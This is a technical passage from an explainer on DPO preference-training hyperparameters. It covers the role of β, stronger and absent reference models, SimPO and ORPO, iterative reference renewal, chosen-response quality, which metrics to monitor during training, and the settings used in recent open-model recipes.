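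Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient for a pair falls below some threshold τ. If h is the change in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, the stopping condition is β · σ(−βh) = τ, which gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is 2τ or less, the gradient is below the threshold from the start. The shift is largest when β is about 4.6τ. A τ of 0.0006 roughly matches the experiment. With that value, the formula gives no shift up to β = 0.0012 and a peak near β = 0.0028. At β = 0.1, the shift is about 11% of its peak value.

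AdamW, a variant of Adam, hides much of this effect unless β is very small, so developers who use it are less likely to see the reversal at ordinary values. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) does suggest that a large β made updates too aggressive in its tests, but results differed only modestly between β values.

Because the shift is multiplied by β, losses can also mislead developers who compare runs with different values of β. A shift of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a shift of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov found two runs with these values of β that had almost identical validation losses. One policy had about three times the KL of the other, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

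Dividing the DPO loss by β removes β's effect on gradient size without moving the optimum. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero for every β. These changes make different values of β easier to compare, but developers can get the same training path from ordinary DPO by adjusting the learning rate.

### Searching for good settings

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters across grids of learning rates and β values. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, which means the best version would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

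The best settings for one dataset often did badly on another. With UltraFeedback in place of the main preference dataset, the settings that had ranked first of nine for the 8B and 14B models ranked last. Settings also transferred poorly between model sizes. The rankings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models were negatively correlated with those for the three larger ones, so choosing settings for a larger model by tuning a very small one could be worse than not tuning at all.

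Short trial runs were more useful than copying settings from a smaller model. The ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4B model, choosing at that point would have found the best setting, whereas copying the best one from the 1.7B model would have given the worst. Each setting had only one run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

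The DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor basis for choosing settings. The setting with the lowest loss typically scored about halfway between the best and worst settings on the benchmarks. The loss was also unreliable among runs with the same β, where the correlation between low loss and high scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. This weakens the evidence from the β sweep by Liu and colleagues, who used validation loss to choose which checkpoint of each run to test.

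### A stronger reference model

The reference model is usually the SFT model that training starts from, but DPO can use any model that assigns probabilities to the responses. With a different reference, the margins no longer start at zero. Suppose the starting policy gives the chosen response a log-probability 2 nats lower than the rejected one, while a stronger reference gives it one 10 nats higher. At β = 0.1, the margin starts at −1.2 and the gradient weight at 0.77 instead of 0.5. Training pushes the policy's log-probability difference towards the reference's and then beyond it, so the policy partly learns to imitate the stronger model.

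Liu and colleagues tested two stronger references. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.4%. The table gives each trained model's best win rate, with the β that produced it:

| Trained model | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% (β = 0.01) | 20.3% (β = 1) | 15.4% (β = 0.01) |
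| Tülu 2 7B | 10.5% (β = 0.02) | 7.9% (β = 1) | 11.2% (β = 1) |

A stronger reference clearly helped in only one of the four cases. In that case, the reference came from the same pretrained model as the policy, and the best β was 100 times larger than with the SFT model as reference. This makes sense because staying close to a better model is useful. With Mistral Instruct as the reference for Tülu 2, training produced unusable text at every β of 0.1 or below.

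Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be compatible with the policy, perhaps through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Tülu 2 gained 0.7 points with Llama 3 as its reference, although the two models use different tokenizers, so compatibility apparently does not require a shared tokenizer. But that gain is within the sampling error, and four combinations are too few to establish what makes a reference compatible.

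### Training without a reference model

Removing the reference model saves memory and computation. The simplest version also removes its log-probabilities from the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x))

Liu and colleagues prove that removing the reference model from the loss corresponds to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. In effect, the reference becomes a model that gives every possible response the same probability, so it provides no protection against incoherent text.

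In their test on Mistral 7B, this loss reached a win rate of 12.8%, while DPO reached 16.3%. Responses were 3.6 times as long as the SFT model's, compared with 1.8 times for DPO. The best β was 100, which they attribute to the entropy bonus. Another possible reason is that a lead of 0.1 nats gives a margin of 10 at this β, so a pair stops affecting training almost as soon as the policy favours the chosen response.

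SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds length normalisation and a target margin γ:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ)

The forgetting experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues used a version that does not divide by length. *GAW-PO* (2026) used β = 10 and γ = 3 for SimPO. With these settings, a pair's gradient weight falls to one half when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.3 nats higher than the rejected one's.

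γ does not stop training there, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. No term in SimPO refers to the starting model, so only a low learning rate and short training keep the policy close to it. These can be hard to set. The *GAW-PO* experiments began with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for SimPO, at which the model did not learn, and then doubled it. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the results of such methods as highly sensitive to β and γ.

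ORPO, proposed by Hong and colleagues in the same year, combines a preference term with the supervised loss on the chosen responses. The supervised loss keeps those responses likely but does not penalise other changes from the starting model. A model trained with ORPO directly from the pretrained Mistral 7B had a win rate of 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.4% for Zephyr, an earlier DPO model that started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and used β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues' best DPO run scored higher than both, so ORPO's apparent advantage may have come from a poorly chosen β for DPO. However, they chose β by its score on the same benchmark, and this choice slightly favours DPO.

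### Renewing the reference model

Developers who train in several rounds can replace the reference model with the latest policy and use that policy to generate new pairs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens if this continues for many rounds of IPO. Let α be the extent to which the new reference follows the current policy, from 0 for the original reference to 1 for full replacement. Each round then gives

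π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^α · π_ref(y|x)^(1−α) · e^(w(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference and w(y) is the response's win rate against the responses sampled in that round. If the policy stops changing, π_new equals π, and the formula becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(w(y)/(β(1−α)))

Setting α to 0.9 therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing β by ten. In the earlier IPO example, where 80% of raters prefer A to B, the best policy at β = 1 gives A 57% of the time. With α = 0.9, the policy settles at 95%. With full replacement, the log-odds of A rise by 0.3 each round, so the probability of A reaches 95% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty, and keeps approaching 100%.

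Chen and colleagues prove that full replacement leads to this kind of collapse whenever preferences follow a sufficiently consistent order. If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. For example, three responses might form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, with the current policy generating all the new pairs. A policy that gives them nearly equal probabilities then starts to oscillate if β is below 0.17 with a fixed reference, or below 0.40 with α = 0.9. With full replacement, it oscillates at every β.

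The team confirmed these patterns by applying the formula to sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They created cycles by comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or style, so the results do not show how common cycles are in practice. They did not train any language models, and developers usually run far fewer rounds than the 3,000 in the simulations. Over a few rounds, the main risk is that responses become less varied. Developers can reduce this risk by raising β, keeping some of the original reference or mixing in responses from a fixed source.

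### The quality of the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues tested which half of a preference pair matters more. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, varying the quality of either the chosen or the rejected responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7% before DPO.

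| Quality of the response that varied | Rejected varied, best response chosen | Chosen varied, worst response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | not applicable |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | not applicable | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones shifted it by at most 2.9. The improvement also widened the quality gap within each pair, so the team ran further tests to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses stayed the same.

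Good chosen responses are valuable but not essential. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can improve by training on pairs in which even the chosen response is weak, provided it is better than the rejected one. In one example from Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 81.5% after DPO on weak data. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on performance is therefore too strong as a general rule.

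If the chosen responses always come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the policy may learn to recognise the two models' habits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from two Qwen3 models underperformed, and tried drawing responses from a wider set of models to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

Sampling some rejected responses on-policy, from the model itself, can also help. When Pan and colleagues did this for 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further improvement.

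### What to monitor during training

Thinking Machines' training software logs the loss, the accuracy, the margin and the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Unlike KL, length and win rate, these metrics can be computed from the stored pairs alone.

| Measurement | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Margin | A rising margin means the policy is fitting the labels. Dividing it by β gives the shift in nats, which developers can compare across runs with different β. |
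| Log-probability of chosen responses | A fall means probability is moving elsewhere. Developers need to read new responses to find out where. |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | If this falls much faster than the chosen one rises, training is mostly suppressing responses. |
| KL on fresh samples | A sharp rise without better responses suggests over-optimisation. |
| Response length | Steady growth without a higher length-corrected win rate suggests the policy is exploiting a preference for length. |
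| Win rate on new prompts | A lasting fall from the peak is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. |

The accuracy in such logs is usually the share of pairs in which the implicit reward is higher for the better response. When Liu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B at β = 0.1, this accuracy was 71.8% on held-out pairs, but the policy gave the better response a higher probability in only 49.5% of those pairs. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model will usually write the better response.

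KL values are only comparable if they are in the same unit. The 0.83 nats per token that Kruzhilov measured would total 332 nats over a 400-token response.

The choice of benchmark affects where training should stop. For the 4B model, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best chat scores, while 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best average on tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics and science questions. The best settings were mostly the same across chat benchmarks but often differed between fixed-answer tests. Two judge models ranked the settings similarly for every model except the smallest, for which their rankings had a correlation of −0.27. If conversation is the goal, the team recommends choosing settings by several chat benchmarks, then checking the other tests for drops in score.

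### Recent open-model recipes

The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) used length-normalised DPO with β = 5 and one pass through the data. They kept β fixed and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs, because performance rose to a peak that depended on the task and then declined. Their final settings were:

| Model | Preference pairs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 150,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
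| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Think models' responses include written reasoning and can be thousands of tokens long. For a 5,000-token response, the equivalent β in ordinary DPO would be only 0.001, so the very low learning rate and the limited data probably did more than β to keep these models near their starting points.

A smaller β might work better for some skills. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct with DPO plus a supervised term. The average score on six mathematics tests was 46.3 at β = 2, 44.4 at β = 5 and 37.7 at β = 15. Because the supervised term had a fixed weight, raising β also changed the balance between the two losses, so stronger regularisation towards the reference model may not be the only cause of the decline.

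*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* searched more widely, trying four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ with β at 5 or 10, and kept the best checkpoint for each dataset. It then repeated the best setup with five random seeds and reported the best result, a practice taken from Tülu 3. Selecting the best of five runs gives a better model to release, but its result overstates how well the recipe typically performs.

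In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral ran online DPO on the reasoning models as a final stage after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation and instruction-following. A reward model scored the policy's own responses during training. It scored them with the written reasoning removed, so the preferences depended only on the final answers.
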